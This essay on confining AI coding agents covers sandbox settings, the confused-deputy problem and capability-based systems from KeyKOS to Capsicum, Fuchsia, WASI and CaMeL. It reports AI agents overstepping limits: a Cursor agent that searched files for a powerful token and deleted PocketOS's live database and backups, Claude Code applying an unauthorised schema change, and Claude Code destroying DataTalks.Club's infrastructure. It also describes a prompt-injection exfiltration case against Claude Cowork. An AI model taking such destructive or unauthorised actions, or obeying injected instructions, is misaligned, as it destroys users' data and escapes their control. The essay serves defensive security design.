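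Organisations can impose settings from outside the workspace. This is the soundest of the three answers because neither the agent nor the project's author can change those settings. But their effect depends on how they combine with user and project settings. In Claude Code, users and projects can add to an organisation's list of writable paths, so that list is only a minimum. They can also add to its list of denied paths, which makes the restrictions stricter.

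Reading is more complicated, because a rule that allows reading a path overrides one that denies reading the region containing it. An exception in a project's settings could therefore reopen a folder that the user had closed in their personal settings. An organisation can prevent this with an option that makes Claude Code recognise only the organisation's own exceptions. A similar option for the network blocks unapproved sites without asking the user.

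A developer working alone has no administrator to do this. They can put restrictions in their personal settings, outside any project, but Anthropic's example of blocking reads of the home directory while leaving the project readable goes in the project's settings file. This is because the shorthand for "this directory" means the project in the project's file, but Claude's settings folder in the user's file. The easiest way to restrict reading therefore puts the restriction in a file that the project's other contributors can edit.

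### Effects that aren't file effects

Zhong and colleagues studied only files, so even their 42% figure leaves out most of what agents do to databases, websites and cloud services. In one such case from their collection, Claude Code wrote its own change to a database's structure and applied it without permission, against the project's written rules.

A program changes data in a database by sending a request to a database server, which checks the password and changes its own files. If the discount test empties a table of orders, the sandbox detects a connection but no forbidden write. A rule about the `server` directory doesn't affect the outcome, which depends on whether the sandbox allows the connection and what the password permits its holder to do.

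The best-known case happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent searched unrelated files, found an access token for the company's hosting provider, Railway, and used it to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

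PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token had "blanket authority", and that the company would never have stored the token if it had known. At first, the company's most recent usable backup was three months old. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the chatbot.

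The token was part of the problem, since any employee who found it could have done the same thing, and a token limited to domains would have prevented the incident. But the agent's behavior also mattered. An employee who hits a mismatched password in a test system doesn't usually search other files for a more powerful credential and try it on the live system, which is partly why companies have been able to leave such tokens in accessible places without harm.

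At the file-system level, the agent only read a short piece of text. But permission to read the file containing the token also gave the agent the authority to delete a company's data, and nothing about the file's location indicated this. Restricting the agent to reading files inside the project would have helped only if the token was stored outside it.

Files in a project can also describe things outside it. Terraform is a program that creates and removes cloud services to match a written description, and it records the services it manages in a state file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* describes how Claude Code, running Terraform for the course platform DataTalks.Club, reportedly destroyed the platform's servers, database and automatic backups. An outdated state file had been restored, and a command to destroy the infrastructure was then allowed to run. Two and a half years of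 data were at risk until Amazon's cloud division restored a copy. The wrong state file was a small error inside the workspace, and git could have quickly restored the right one, but it could not have restored the database.

Blocking the network by default prevents much of this, and it is the main reason a file boundary works as well as it does. The network limit also depends on the file limit. Anthropic warns that without a file limit, a compromised agent could tamper with the system to regain network access. It also warns that letting sandboxed commands connect to some services on the same computer, such as Docker, can in effect give them access to the whole machine.

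Developers have to approve some connections, and each approval can allow more than they expect. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude Cowork upload other workspace files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential. It concluded that approving a site grants every function someone can reach through it.

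The same reasoning applies to passwords and tokens, and here the user can do more than the harness. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a limited session token that the company can cancel separately. The web shop's developer could similarly give the tests their own database, with a password that opens nothing else, so that an agent that emptied the orders table would delete only test data.

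## What is the alternative to access by name?

Tests that are given only the test database's password can't open the live database, because they don't have its password. Files on an ordinary computer lack this protection, because every program the developer runs can open the developer's files by path.

An operating system usually decides whether to open a file by checking some form of access control list, a record attached to the file of who may use it. Capability-based security instead gives each program a list of the objects it may use. Each entry is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives the right to use it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) compare a capability to a ticket that is all the proof its holder needs.

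A program can't make up a capability the way it can write down a path. The operating system keeps a list of the program's capabilities where the program can't alter it, and the program refers to each one by number. If a program has four capabilities and asks for the ninth, the system has nothing to open. Saltzer and Schroeder describe one way to build this into hardware. Every word of memory has an extra bit that marks it as a capability, and ordinary instructions clear that bit whenever they write to the word, so a program can't compute a new capability, though it can copy one it has received.

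According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's history of the field, the term "capability" dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT designed a hypothetical operating system for computers that run many people's programs at once. One purpose of the design was to let a programmer debug a faulty program by giving it only a few capabilities, so that it couldn't destroy the programmer's other files. People now confine coding agents for much the same reason.

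Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege, that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. Another of their principles is to start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake then tends to block something and somebody notices. If a system starts from full access and lists exceptions, a forgotten exception may go unnoticed for years. Sandboxes for coding agents generally follow this advice for writing files but not for reading them.

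### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) calls the story "nearly true" and places it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT, so Hardy's team gave it a licence to write files in its home directory. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. One user named BILL as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and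 the billing records were lost.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there, and the directory didn't exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code. A check for BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy points out that the code had been correct and became wrong only when his team added the licence.

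He attributes the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It ran with the user's rights, and its licence also let it write in SYSX. The compiler was meant to use the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a name, so it couldn't specify which right it was using. This made it a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority because someone with less authority chose the name it acts on.

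Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

With capabilities, the compiler receives a reference to STAT when someone installs the compiler. A user who wants debugging output opens a file, using only the user's own rights, and passes the opened file to the compiler. The compiler writes statistics through one reference and debugging output through the other, so it never has to decide whether a file name is acceptable. A user who has no right to change BILL can't open it for writing, and so can't send debugging output there. If the user does have that right, the output goes where an authorised person sent it.

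A careless programmer could still write code that sends the debugging output to STAT. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) concedes that no security model prevents bad programs. It makes the narrower claim that if naming a thing always brings the right to use it, an outsider can't direct a program's authority at something the outsider couldn't use.

The GhostApproval flaw has the same structure as Hardy's story. A malicious project's author had no right to change the developer's private files, but used a link to point the harness to them, and the harness wrote to them with the developer's rights.

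### Passing an opened file

Unix systems already support both styles. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two ways to copy a file from the command line. `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` has to run with all of the user's file access. With `cat`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which reads from one and writes to the other. Unix still gives `cat` all the user's rights, as it does every program the user runs, but `cat` needs only the two opened files for this job.

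Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a fix for Hardy's compiler in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler as a file descriptor, the number a Unix program uses to refer to a file it has open.

File descriptors are close to being capabilities, but Miller and colleagues do not call them equivalent, because the channels through which one running program can send a descriptor to another depend on access lists. The larger problem is that a program with two descriptors can still open a third file by name. Giving a program descriptors for the right files therefore limits it only if it also loses the ability to open others by name.

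### How a program gets a reference

A capability system must therefore control every way a program can acquire a reference. The object-capability model, the version that Miller and colleagues defend, allows four. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), explains them with the characters Alice, Bob and Carol, who stand for programs or the objects they use. The table applies the four ways to the web shop.

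| Rule | How Bob gets a reference to Carol | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Bob already has it when the analysis starts | The developer's shell starts with the home directory |
| Parenthood | Bob creates Carol | The test runner creates a temporary file |
| Endowment | Alice creates Bob and gives him a reference she holds | The shell starts the agent with a handle to `server` |
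| Introduction | Alice, who can reach both, sends Bob a message containing a reference to Carol | The developer later passes the agent the price list |

A program can't get a reference by searching the disk or guessing a name. Miller and Shapiro summarise the rules for acquiring one as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects two groups of programs, nothing inside either group can create one.

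This makes it possible to work out in advance what an untrusted program could ever affect. Miller's thesis compares three sets of effects. *EA* (eventual authority) is what programs will in fact be able to cause. It depends on everything they will do, so nobody can calculate it in practice. *TA* (topology-based authority) is the most that the arrangement of references could allow if every program misbehaved. It is easy to calculate but usually far too large. *BA* (behaviour-based authority) takes into account how some well-understood programs behave. The three are related as follows:

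*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*

Each set lies inside the next, so an effect missing from *BA* is also missing from *EA*, and the user can rule it out.

Suppose the agent can send messages to a small helper program that commits files to git, and only the helper can write to the repository's history. If we look only at references, the agent might be able to destroy the history, because the helper has write access. But if the helper's code only adds commits, the agent can't delete old ones through it. Miller and Shapiro recommend judging possible adversaries by their references alone, and relying on a program's behaviour only when one understands the program. For a coding agent, that means assuming the model may request anything and relying only on the short, ordinary programs around it.

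### Lending less, and taking it back

A plain capability gives full and permanent access to an object, which is often more than the developer wants to lend. The developer can instead lend access to an intermediary.

To give Bob a weaker version of her reference, Alice creates an object that forwards only some requests, then gives Bob a reference to that object. If it forwards read requests and ignores write requests, Bob has read-only access. The same method can express rules that a file system has no setting for. For example, an intermediary for the shop's order records could return the average order value but not any single order.

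To make Bob's access to Carol revocable, Alice creates a forwarder with an off switch. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were Carol until Alice turns it off. Anyone Bob has passed it to then loses access too. David Redell described this method in 1974.

For the field rename, the developer could lend the agent `common` through a forwarder and switch the forwarder off once the tests passed. Access would end with the job, whereas a directory in a settings file remains available until someone remembers to remove it. Revoking access doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so a copy of a customer's order could remain in the model's conversation.

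### A directory can be a capability too

Capability systems can still have directories. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a directory, which they call a catalog, as a list of names, each paired with a capability. Someone who holds a capability for the catalog can use everything in it, including other catalogs and their contents. Hardy's capability system, KeyKOS, also had directories, which programs reached through capabilities.

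A handle to `server` is therefore a capability, provided that the program holding it can't use `..` or a link to reach files outside that directory. It covers every file under `server`, but the capability model doesn't limit how much a capability can cover. Anyone who objects to the workspace on capability grounds has to say whether they object to how the agent holds its authority or to how much one grant covers.

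Hardy's compiler shows that how much authority a program has and how it holds that authority are separate questions. The compiler needed access to one file, but his team gave it access to a directory. It also held that authority in the wrong way. Fixing either problem would have protected the billing records from that user's request, but the results would have differed.

| | Access to all of SYSX | Access to STAT only |
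|---|---|---|
| Right attached to the compiler, file chosen by name | A user can have BILL overwritten | BILL is safe, but a user can have STAT overwritten |
| Reference handed to the compiler | No user can redirect the output, but a bug could still damage BILL | No user can redirect the output, and a bug could damage only STAT |

Today's agent sandboxes are between the two rows. They give one group of processes its own limits on writing, which is much better than relying on the developer's account. But inside those limits, every program can use every file by name, so the code formatter can rewrite the tests and the test runner can delete the documentation. For reading, most sandboxes are still in the top row, and the directory is nearly the whole disk.

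Moving to the bottom row wouldn't prevent most of the harm inside the project. An agent with a perfectly secure handle to `server` can still throw away two days of uncommitted work. Only smaller or weaker references, such as read-only access to the tests, would help. But references can also be too small. Saltzer and Schroeder note that people make mistakes when a protection system doesn't match how they think about their goals. A developer thinks of `server` as one thing and would struggle to manage four hundred separate references to its files.

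### Three old objections

Capabilities solve the compiler problem, but ordinary computers still rely on accounts and lists, partly because many researchers believed capabilities had basic defects. In their 2003 paper, Miller and colleagues argued against three such beliefs, which they called myths.

Miller and colleagues dispute the claim that capabilities and access lists are the same thing. The claim rests on a table with a row for every user and a column for every file, where each cell records what that user may do with that file. An access list is one column and a capability list is one row, so both seem to contain the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table is a snapshot, which doesn't show how rights change or how a program refers to a file when it requests one. With access lists, a program needs a system of names separate from the permissions, and that separation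 caused the failure of Hardy's compiler. Access lists also tend to record people's accounts, because nobody could update them every time a program starts or stops. The developer's test runner and email program therefore share a row, whereas in a capability system each running program has its own.

Another belief was that capabilities spread out of control, since anyone who has one can give a copy to anyone else. Boebert made an influential argument for this in 1984, with the example of a secret file and a public one. Bob may read both but write only to the secret one, so he can't leak anything. Alice, who may write to the public file, stores her capability to do so inside that file. Bob reads it, and now he can copy secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues accept that this works if a capability is just a string of characters, like a password. In most capability systems, capabilities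 aren't just strings, and the kernel treats reading data and receiving capabilities as different operations, so Bob can be allowed to do the first but not the second. Under the introduction rule, Alice also can't give Bob a capability unless she already has a reference that lets her send him capabilities.

The third belief was that nobody can take a capability back. That is literally true, but Redell's forwarder provides a way around it. Bob keeps his reference to the forwarder, but the reference no longer does anything once the forwarder is disabled.

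The paper didn't convince everyone. In *Notice of New Thread* (2003), Miller reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected it and invited people to discuss "our failure to convince". Twelve years later, Jerry Leichter praised the paper on a cryptography mailing list but said it "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint about capabilities with an extension to the model. In reply, Frantz (2015) admitted only to "an overtone of annoyance that these myths persist".

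Leichter's complaint about the forwarder seems unfair, since the forwarder is an ordinary program that follows the same rules as everything else. The complaint is stronger as a point about practice, because Alice has to decide to use a forwarder before she gives Bob access. If she gives him a direct reference and changes her mind the next day, in this model she can revoke his access only by destroying Carol. With an access list, she can delete Bob's name at any time.

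Saltzer and Schroeder had also raised the problem of finding out who has access, which forwarders do little to solve. An access list shows this in one place. In a capability system, someone has to trace every copy of every reference, and forwarders make the tracing harder. Miller and Shapiro respond that a list of direct permissions is misleading anyway, because it leaves out everyone who can act through an intermediary. They are right about that, but an auditor would still like a list. The advantage of lists is smaller on a developer's own computer, where the access list for a tax return would show only that every program the developer runs can read it.

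Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise was to use capabilities at the lowest level of the system and keep an access list above them as the official record. Unix does roughly this when a program opens a file, checking its list once and then giving the program a descriptor. Hardy warned that systems that mix the two approaches sometimes lose more from the combined disadvantages than they gain, and his compiler problem can still occur on Unix.

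### Can a language model use capabilities?

The repaired compiler works because ordinary code keeps its two references separate. The method is less obviously useful for an agent, because its model refers to files in words and receives all its information as text.

A model can't open a file or hold a capability itself, but the harness can do both for it. Suppose the harness keeps a table for each session, with an entry `code` for the `server` directory and an entry `prices` for one price list, and accepts only tool calls that start from one of these entries. The model still chooses files by writing words, but only from those the developer has given it access to. The path of the tax return isn't in the table, so the harness rejects it. An invented entry is harmless, as an invented number was in Dennis and Van Horn's design, because the right comes from the table and not from the word. The operating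 system must restrict commands in the same way, or the agent could use a shell to open the tax return by its path.

The mixture of texts is a harder problem. The compiler received the user's file and the statistics file in separate places, but a model receives the developer's request, the project's files and the output of commands in a single stream, and any of them may contain something that reads like an instruction. Suppose the agent has references to both `client` and `server`, and a stranger has written a prompt injection into a file in `client` that asks for a customer's order from `server`. The stranger has no right to read `server`, but the agent does, so the stranger only has to describe the file to make the agent a confused deputy, even though it uses capabilities.

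Miller and colleagues say that a deputy must keep track of the purpose for which it received each authority. A programmer can write a compiler that always does this, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will. Capabilities still limit the damage, since a prompt injection can't make the agent use a reference it doesn't have. That is a good reason to give the agent few references, although capabilities can't establish whose request it is carrying out.

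### CaMeL's different kind of capability

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to separate the requests by dividing the work between two models. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, by Krti Tallam and Emma Miller (2025), describes a privileged model that receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model handles untrusted text and must return its answers in a fixed format. An ordinary program carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its source and who may access it, and checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

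Suppose the developer asks the agent to read a customer's bug report and save the order number in a file. The privileged model writes a plan with those two steps. The quarantined model extracts the order number. If the bug report also contains an instruction to upload the passwords, the instruction doesn't add a step to the plan, because the quarantined model reads the report but doesn't choose the actions.

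CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels that describe pieces of data, and a separate policy decides what may happen to that data. Unlike a classical capability, which lets a program use an object because the program holds the reference, a CaMeL label grants no authority. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this kind of control under another heading, "putting strings on information". Their example was a military system called ADEPT, which marked each new file with the highest secrecy level of anything used to create it.

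Classical capabilities and labels can complement each other. A classical capability determines whether the agent can reach `server`, but has no effect on data once the agent has read it. A label follows the data, so a policy could let the agent read a customer's order but stop it from writing that order into the public `client` repository.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injections. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL's default of rejecting any tool call whose inputs depend on untrusted data. They also note that its use of two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a large organisation would have to maintain a policy for every tool.

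The design suits office errands better than program repairs. When the developer types "fix the failing test", nobody can write the full plan in advance, because the error message determines which file to open next and that file determines the one after. If error messages and source files count as untrusted, nearly every useful edit depends on untrusted data. The policy could make an exception for edits inside `server`, but that would again make the directory the boundary of the agent's authority.

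Tallam and Miller propose relaxing the rules for less risky actions. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes to the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and irreversible or public actions would need full checks and strong approval. Most of a coding agent's work would fall in the middle group, where it would ask for confirmations that people stop reading.

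CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. In Anthropic's exercise, it would have treated the hidden request for cloud credentials as the user's own and could have included it in the plan.

### Newer proposals

*CapSeal* (2026) applies the idea to passwords and keys. The agent receives a capability that is valid for one session and lets it request certain operations. A separate program uses the password or key to carry out those operations, so the agent never sees it. With a system like CapSeal, the agent at PocketOS would have found no token in the company's files to misuse.

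*DelegateGuard* (2026) deals with agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. It turns the user's authorisation into capabilities that specify a purpose, the permitted operations and the places data may go. An agent can pass on a weaker version of a capability but never a stronger one. When the user withdraws a capability, every agent further down the chain loses it too, as with Redell's forwarder. A program outside the model checks every action that moves data, so persuasive text can't bypass the check.

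*AGENTCAP* (2026), *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which all concern language-model agents, also cite Hardy's account of the compiler.

*DelegateGuard* acknowledges that passing on ever weaker rights is enough only in some cases, and recommends also checking the content that leaves through permitted channels. Those checks would matter in the field rename. The agent's references to the server's tests and the client's tests are both legitimate, and only the content of the new test shows whether its sample order belongs to a real customer.

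## How do capability-based systems grant access to files?

Systems like DelegateGuard are new, but operating systems have used capabilities since the 1970s. A program that starts with no access can't do any work, so their designers needed a way to give it access to files, preferably without asking the user about each one.

### Systems built only from references

KeyKOS, which Hardy and others began at Tymshare in the 1970s, calls its capabilities keys. A new process has only the keys that its creator gives it. To use a file, a program needs a key to that file or to a directory that lists it. The kernel doesn't handle file names. A directory is an object that returns a key when a program sends it a name, so a program without a key to a directory can't use a name to get access to a file.

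Ordinary programs lose their open files when they stop, which is partly why they need paths to find them again. KeyKOS regularly saved the state of the whole machine to disk, and after a power cut its programs resumed with the keys they had held. EROS, a research system from the 1990s, kept this design on newer hardware.

seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. It uses capabilities to control memory, threads and message channels, and leaves files to an ordinary program running on top of it. That program can give a client a channel marked with a number the client can't change, and treat every message on the channel as a request about one particular file. seL4 also records which capabilities derive from which. Someone who holds the original can delete every capability derived from it with one call, so revoking access doesn't require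 a forwarder like Redell's.

Existing programs don't fit these systems well. KeyKOS ran Unix programs by emulating Unix, and seL4 systems often run Linux in a virtual machine. In both cases the programs inside still share one tree of names, and the capabilities confine only the Unix or Linux system as a whole. *A Practical UNIX Capability System* (Langley, 2005) describes earlier capability systems as excellent but with "too high a barrier to entry".

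### Capsicum: giving up names partway through

In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) tried to lower that barrier by adding capabilities to FreeBSD, which now includes them. Under Capsicum, a program starts like any Unix program, with all of the user's access. It opens the files it will need and then makes a system call to enter capability mode, which it can't leave. In this mode, neither the program nor any process it starts can open a file by its full path, contact a network address of its choice, or signal another process by number.

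A process in capability mode can still use the file descriptors it already holds. If one of them refers to a directory, the process can open files in that directory by relative path. For example, a process with a descriptor for `server` could open `src/cart.js`, but it couldn't open the same file as `/home/dev/shop/server/src/cart.js`. If it needs a file from somewhere else, a process that isn't in capability mode has to open the file and send it the descriptor.

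The 2010 version also refused every path containing `..`, even one that never left the directory. A rule against climbing above the starting directory works only if the tree doesn't change during a lookup, and two cooperating sandboxes could rearrange it to escape. Watson and colleagues therefore chose the total ban as the simplest safe rule. FreeBSD has since allowed `..` in some paths.

An ordinary Unix descriptor gives broad rights, so a program that opened a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore attaches to a descriptor a list of allowed operations, chosen from about 60. A program can make a copy of the descriptor with fewer rights, but not more. Capsicum has no general way to take back a descriptor from another process, but a program can end a process it started by closing a special descriptor that refers to that process.

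Watson and colleagues adapted four programs:

| Program | Code added | What the confined part could still use |
|---|---|---|
| `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic | About 10 lines | The capture device and the terminal's output |
| `dhclient`, which obtains a network address | 2 lines | The system log, its file of past addresses and a network socket |
| `gzip`, which compresses files | 409 lines, or 16% of the program | One input file and one output file |
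| The Chromium web browser | About 100 lines | Fonts and other resources that the browser passes to it |

The small changes still caused unexpected problems. `tcpdump` looks up the names of the computers whose traffic it displays, using a library that reads its settings file only when the file is first needed. By then, `tcpdump` was in capability mode and couldn't open the file, so the researchers had to send the lookups to a separate helper program.

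When the risky compression code in `gzip` was moved into its own process, the new version unexpectedly seemed faster than the original. The compression level had not been passed to the new process, so it was using the wrong setting, and the compiler could not detect the mistake.

Sandboxing Chromium with Capsicum took 100 lines of code, compared with 22,350 for its Windows sandbox and 11,301 for one of its Linux sandboxes. These figures slightly understate the work involved, because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes that pass files to each other. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that such a short change would have been impossible without that earlier work.

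Capsicum added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on a descriptor, or between 4% and 10% for the calls Watson and colleagues tested. Creating a sandboxed process, exchanging a message with it and closing it took about 1.5 milliseconds, and each run of the sandboxed `gzip` took 2.4 milliseconds longer than the ordinary version. For files of around 512 KB, the two versions were within 5% of each other. On the 2010 computer they used, a test suite that started a thousand sandboxed processes would take a second or two longer. Watson and colleagues considered programming effort the biggest problem, since a developer has to divide a program into communicating parts and then work out whether the division improves security.

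### Fuchsia: a private tree for each program

A FreeBSD program has to give up its access to shared names, whereas a program in Fuchsia, Google's capability-based operating system, never has that access. According to Fuchsia's documentation, a new process can't even allocate memory or run code until its creator gives it the means to do so.

When a packaged program starts on Fuchsia, it receives a table that pairs path prefixes with handles. Typically, `/pkg` leads to a read-only copy of the program's own files, `/data` to its private storage and `/tmp` to its temporary files. These entries form the program's namespace, the private tree in which it looks up names. Since Fuchsia has no root file system, `/data/prices.csv` in one program has no connection with `/data/prices.csv` in another. To open a file, the program sends a relative path to a directory whose handle it holds, and that path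 can only lead to something inside that directory.

Fuchsia's *Dot Dot Considered Harmful* explains why directories should not accept `..`. If they did, anyone with a handle to one directory, such as `server`, could ask for its parent, then the parent's parent, and eventually reach the whole disk.

Existing programs use `..` all the time, so a library inside each program removes it, along with the preceding name, before sending the request. This is safe without symbolic links, which Fuchsia didn't have when its developers wrote this explanation. For `cd ..`, the shell remembers the text of its current path, much as the Korn shell did. Fuchsia's file servers don't resolve `..`, so the disagreement Pike complained of can't arise. A mistaken path can lead only to something the program already has access to.

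A Fuchsia program declares the directories it wants and the operations it needs, such as reading or writing. Its parent program can offer a directory under another name, offer only a subdirectory, or remove some of the rights. In an example from Fuchsia's *Directory capabilities*, a program asks to read and write a directory but its parent offers only reading, so the directory doesn't appear in the program's namespace at all. This is stricter than providing the directory read-only, but an agent asked to rename the order field would find out, before changing the other two repositories, that it couldn't write to `common`. The program that provides a directory can also end access later by closing its end of the connection.

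Fuchsia supports many Unix functions, but its *What do we mean by libc?* lists large omissions, including the usual calls for starting another program. Developers therefore have to recompile their software and often change it. Some software, such as parts of Android apps, exists only in compiled form. To run such software, Fuchsia's *RFC-0082* proposed Starnix, a layer that runs Linux programs unmodified. Fuchsia now documents Starnix as part of the system.

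Linux programs are written for a single tree of files, so Starnix builds one from the directories it holds. In the proposal's example, Starnix's directory `/data/root` appears to the Linux programs as `/`. All the programs in one Starnix instance share that tree, so a test runner could open any file in it by path. But the tree contains only what Starnix was given, and a second instance can have a different tree.

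### WASI: directories at the start

WebAssembly is a portable form of compiled code first used in web browsers. Outside a browser, a program called a runtime executes it, and the code can use files, clocks and the network through a standard set of functions called WASI. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) argues that ordinary file permissions were designed to protect users from each other, but the greater danger now comes from code that people run themselves, such as a library with a new and malicious maintainer.

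According to WASI's *Security*, a program begins with no access to anything outside itself. Whoever starts it lists some directories, called preopened directories, and the runtime opens them and passes the program a handle to each. To open a file, the program must provide one of these handles and a relative path. A program written for the first version of WASI cannot request another directory later, though it can pass a handle to code it calls.

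WASI resolves paths much as `openat2` does under its "beneath" rule. It refuses a path that leaves the directory and comes back, partly because even a successful lookup would reveal which directories exist outside.

The first version of WASI also gave each descriptor a detailed list of rights, as Capsicum does. A later draft by Dan Gohman, who led the work on files, dropped the list because it didn't correspond to anything in Unix or Windows and because nobody could be sure what some of the rights meant. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, now lets the user make each preopened directory read-only or writable.

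For finer control, a developer can put a second WebAssembly program between the first one and the real files. WASI's design principles call this interposition, and it works like the forwarders Miller and Shapiro describe. The web shop's developer could let a code formatter see all of `server` but have the second program refuse changes to the tests. The formatter wouldn't need to be modified, because it would call the same functions as before.

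WASI still uses descriptors for files, but it has moved away from handles for networks to make programming easier. In version 0.2, a program had to include a network handle with certain requests. Version 0.3, released in June 2026, grants network access to the whole program at once, so a request no longer shows which grant it relies on.

Older programs need recompiling for WASI, but those that already open files relative to a directory may need no other changes. For programs that use full paths, Mozilla recommends a library called `libpreopen`, which keeps a list of paths and their handles. The program opens a path as usual, and the library looks up the matching handle.

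This reintroduces Hardy's problem on a small scale. Suppose his compiler held one preopened directory for its statistics and another for users' output. A user could name the statistics file as the output file, and `libpreopen` would supply the handle needed to overwrite it. The billing records would be safe if they were in neither directory, but the compiler would again be using a name supplied by someone else to choose which authority to use.

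Other parts of Unix are missing from WASI or behave differently. WASI has no function for finding or changing the current directory, so Free Pascal's library imitates one, according to the language's wiki. A program that receives the whole disk treats `/` as its current directory, wherever the user launched it. In a Wasmtime bug report reproduced in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2023), a program granted the whole disk still couldn't follow an ordinary symbolic link, probably because the link contained an absolute path.

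### When choosing a file also grants it

Capsicum, Fuchsia and WASI all rely on another program to decide which files to hand over. For a word processor or photo editor, the user already makes that decision by choosing a file in a dialog.

Capability-based systems can grant access to files through a powerbox, a trusted file picker that runs outside the program and has access to all the user's files. The program starts without access to the user's documents. When the user picks a document in the powerbox, that choice gives the program access to it. An ordinary file dialog only tells the program which path the user chose, and the program could have opened that file, or any other, without asking.

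CapDesk, an experimental desktop, introduced this approach, and Hewlett-Packard researchers brought it to Windows XP with Polaris, which ran unmodified programs such as Excel in a restricted account. Excel could use its program files and fonts, which it needs every time it runs, but no spreadsheets. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that the restricted account could use, started Excel there, and copied any changes back to the original. If the user later clicked File Open, Polaris replaced Excel's dialog with its own.

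Polaris used copies because some programs, such as Word, create temporary files beside the document. Without a copy, Word would have needed permission to write to the document's whole folder, which could contain everything else the user had written. Copying also made access easy to withdraw. Once the copying stopped, even because of a crash, the restricted account could no longer change the original.

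About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard, and some elsewhere, used the first test version from June 2005. One executive used it for several days before the researchers mentioned installing it. But it had trouble when a spreadsheet referred to others, because the user had picked only the first one. The problem is much worse for source code, where nearly every file refers to others.

Apple uses a powerbox for sandboxed Mac apps. Each app starts with a private folder, and its open and save dialogs run in a separate process. If the user picks a folder, the app can use everything in it. This access normally ends when the app quits, but the app can save a security-scoped bookmark, a record that lets it regain access to the same item later. Apps that use Apple's standard dialogs need little change.

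Flatpak, a system for packaging Linux apps, has a similar picker. When the user chooses a file the app can't access, a service called the document portal makes the file appear in a directory the app can access. The app opens it with an ordinary path, so existing code for reading and writing files still works. The path works because the portal has granted the app access to the file, and the user can withdraw that access later.

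### What replaces the click?

A powerbox doesn't add work for people opening files themselves, because they would have picked the file anyway. But an agent picks its own files. A developer who types "fix the failing test" hasn't chosen `src/cart.js` and may not remember that it exists.

The harness could show a picker whenever the agent needed another file, but the picker would then amount to a slow approval request. If a session involved 200 files and each choice took five seconds, the developer would spend almost 17 minutes choosing files.

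Some of the developer's choices can still count as grants. If the developer drags a file into the conversation or types its name in the request, the harness could open that file and add it to what the agent holds. The harness would have to take the name from the developer's own input, because a name the model produced might come from a prompt injection. This covers only the first file or two, because the agent learns of the next file from the test's error message, which the developer didn't write.

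A user can easily grant access to hundreds of files in one click only by choosing a folder, as in Anthropic's Cowork. A developer who picks `server` in a powerbox, a trusted file dialog, grants the same directory that the workspace rule would have granted. The powerbox makes the grant clearer and easier to enforce, but not smaller.

### Whole directories, but held as references

Most capability-based systems can grant access to single files, but they also grant access to directories, because programs need groups of files that would be tedious to list one by one.

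| System | A typical directory grant | How the program names a file in it | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | A descriptor for a directory | A path relative to the descriptor | The program closes it or exits |
| Fuchsia | A handle placed in the program's private tree | A path in that tree, which a library makes relative | The provider closes the connection, or the program exits |
| WASI | A preopened directory | A path relative to the handle | The program closes the handle or exits |
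| macOS | A folder the user picks | An ordinary full path | The app gives it up or quits, unless it saved a bookmark |
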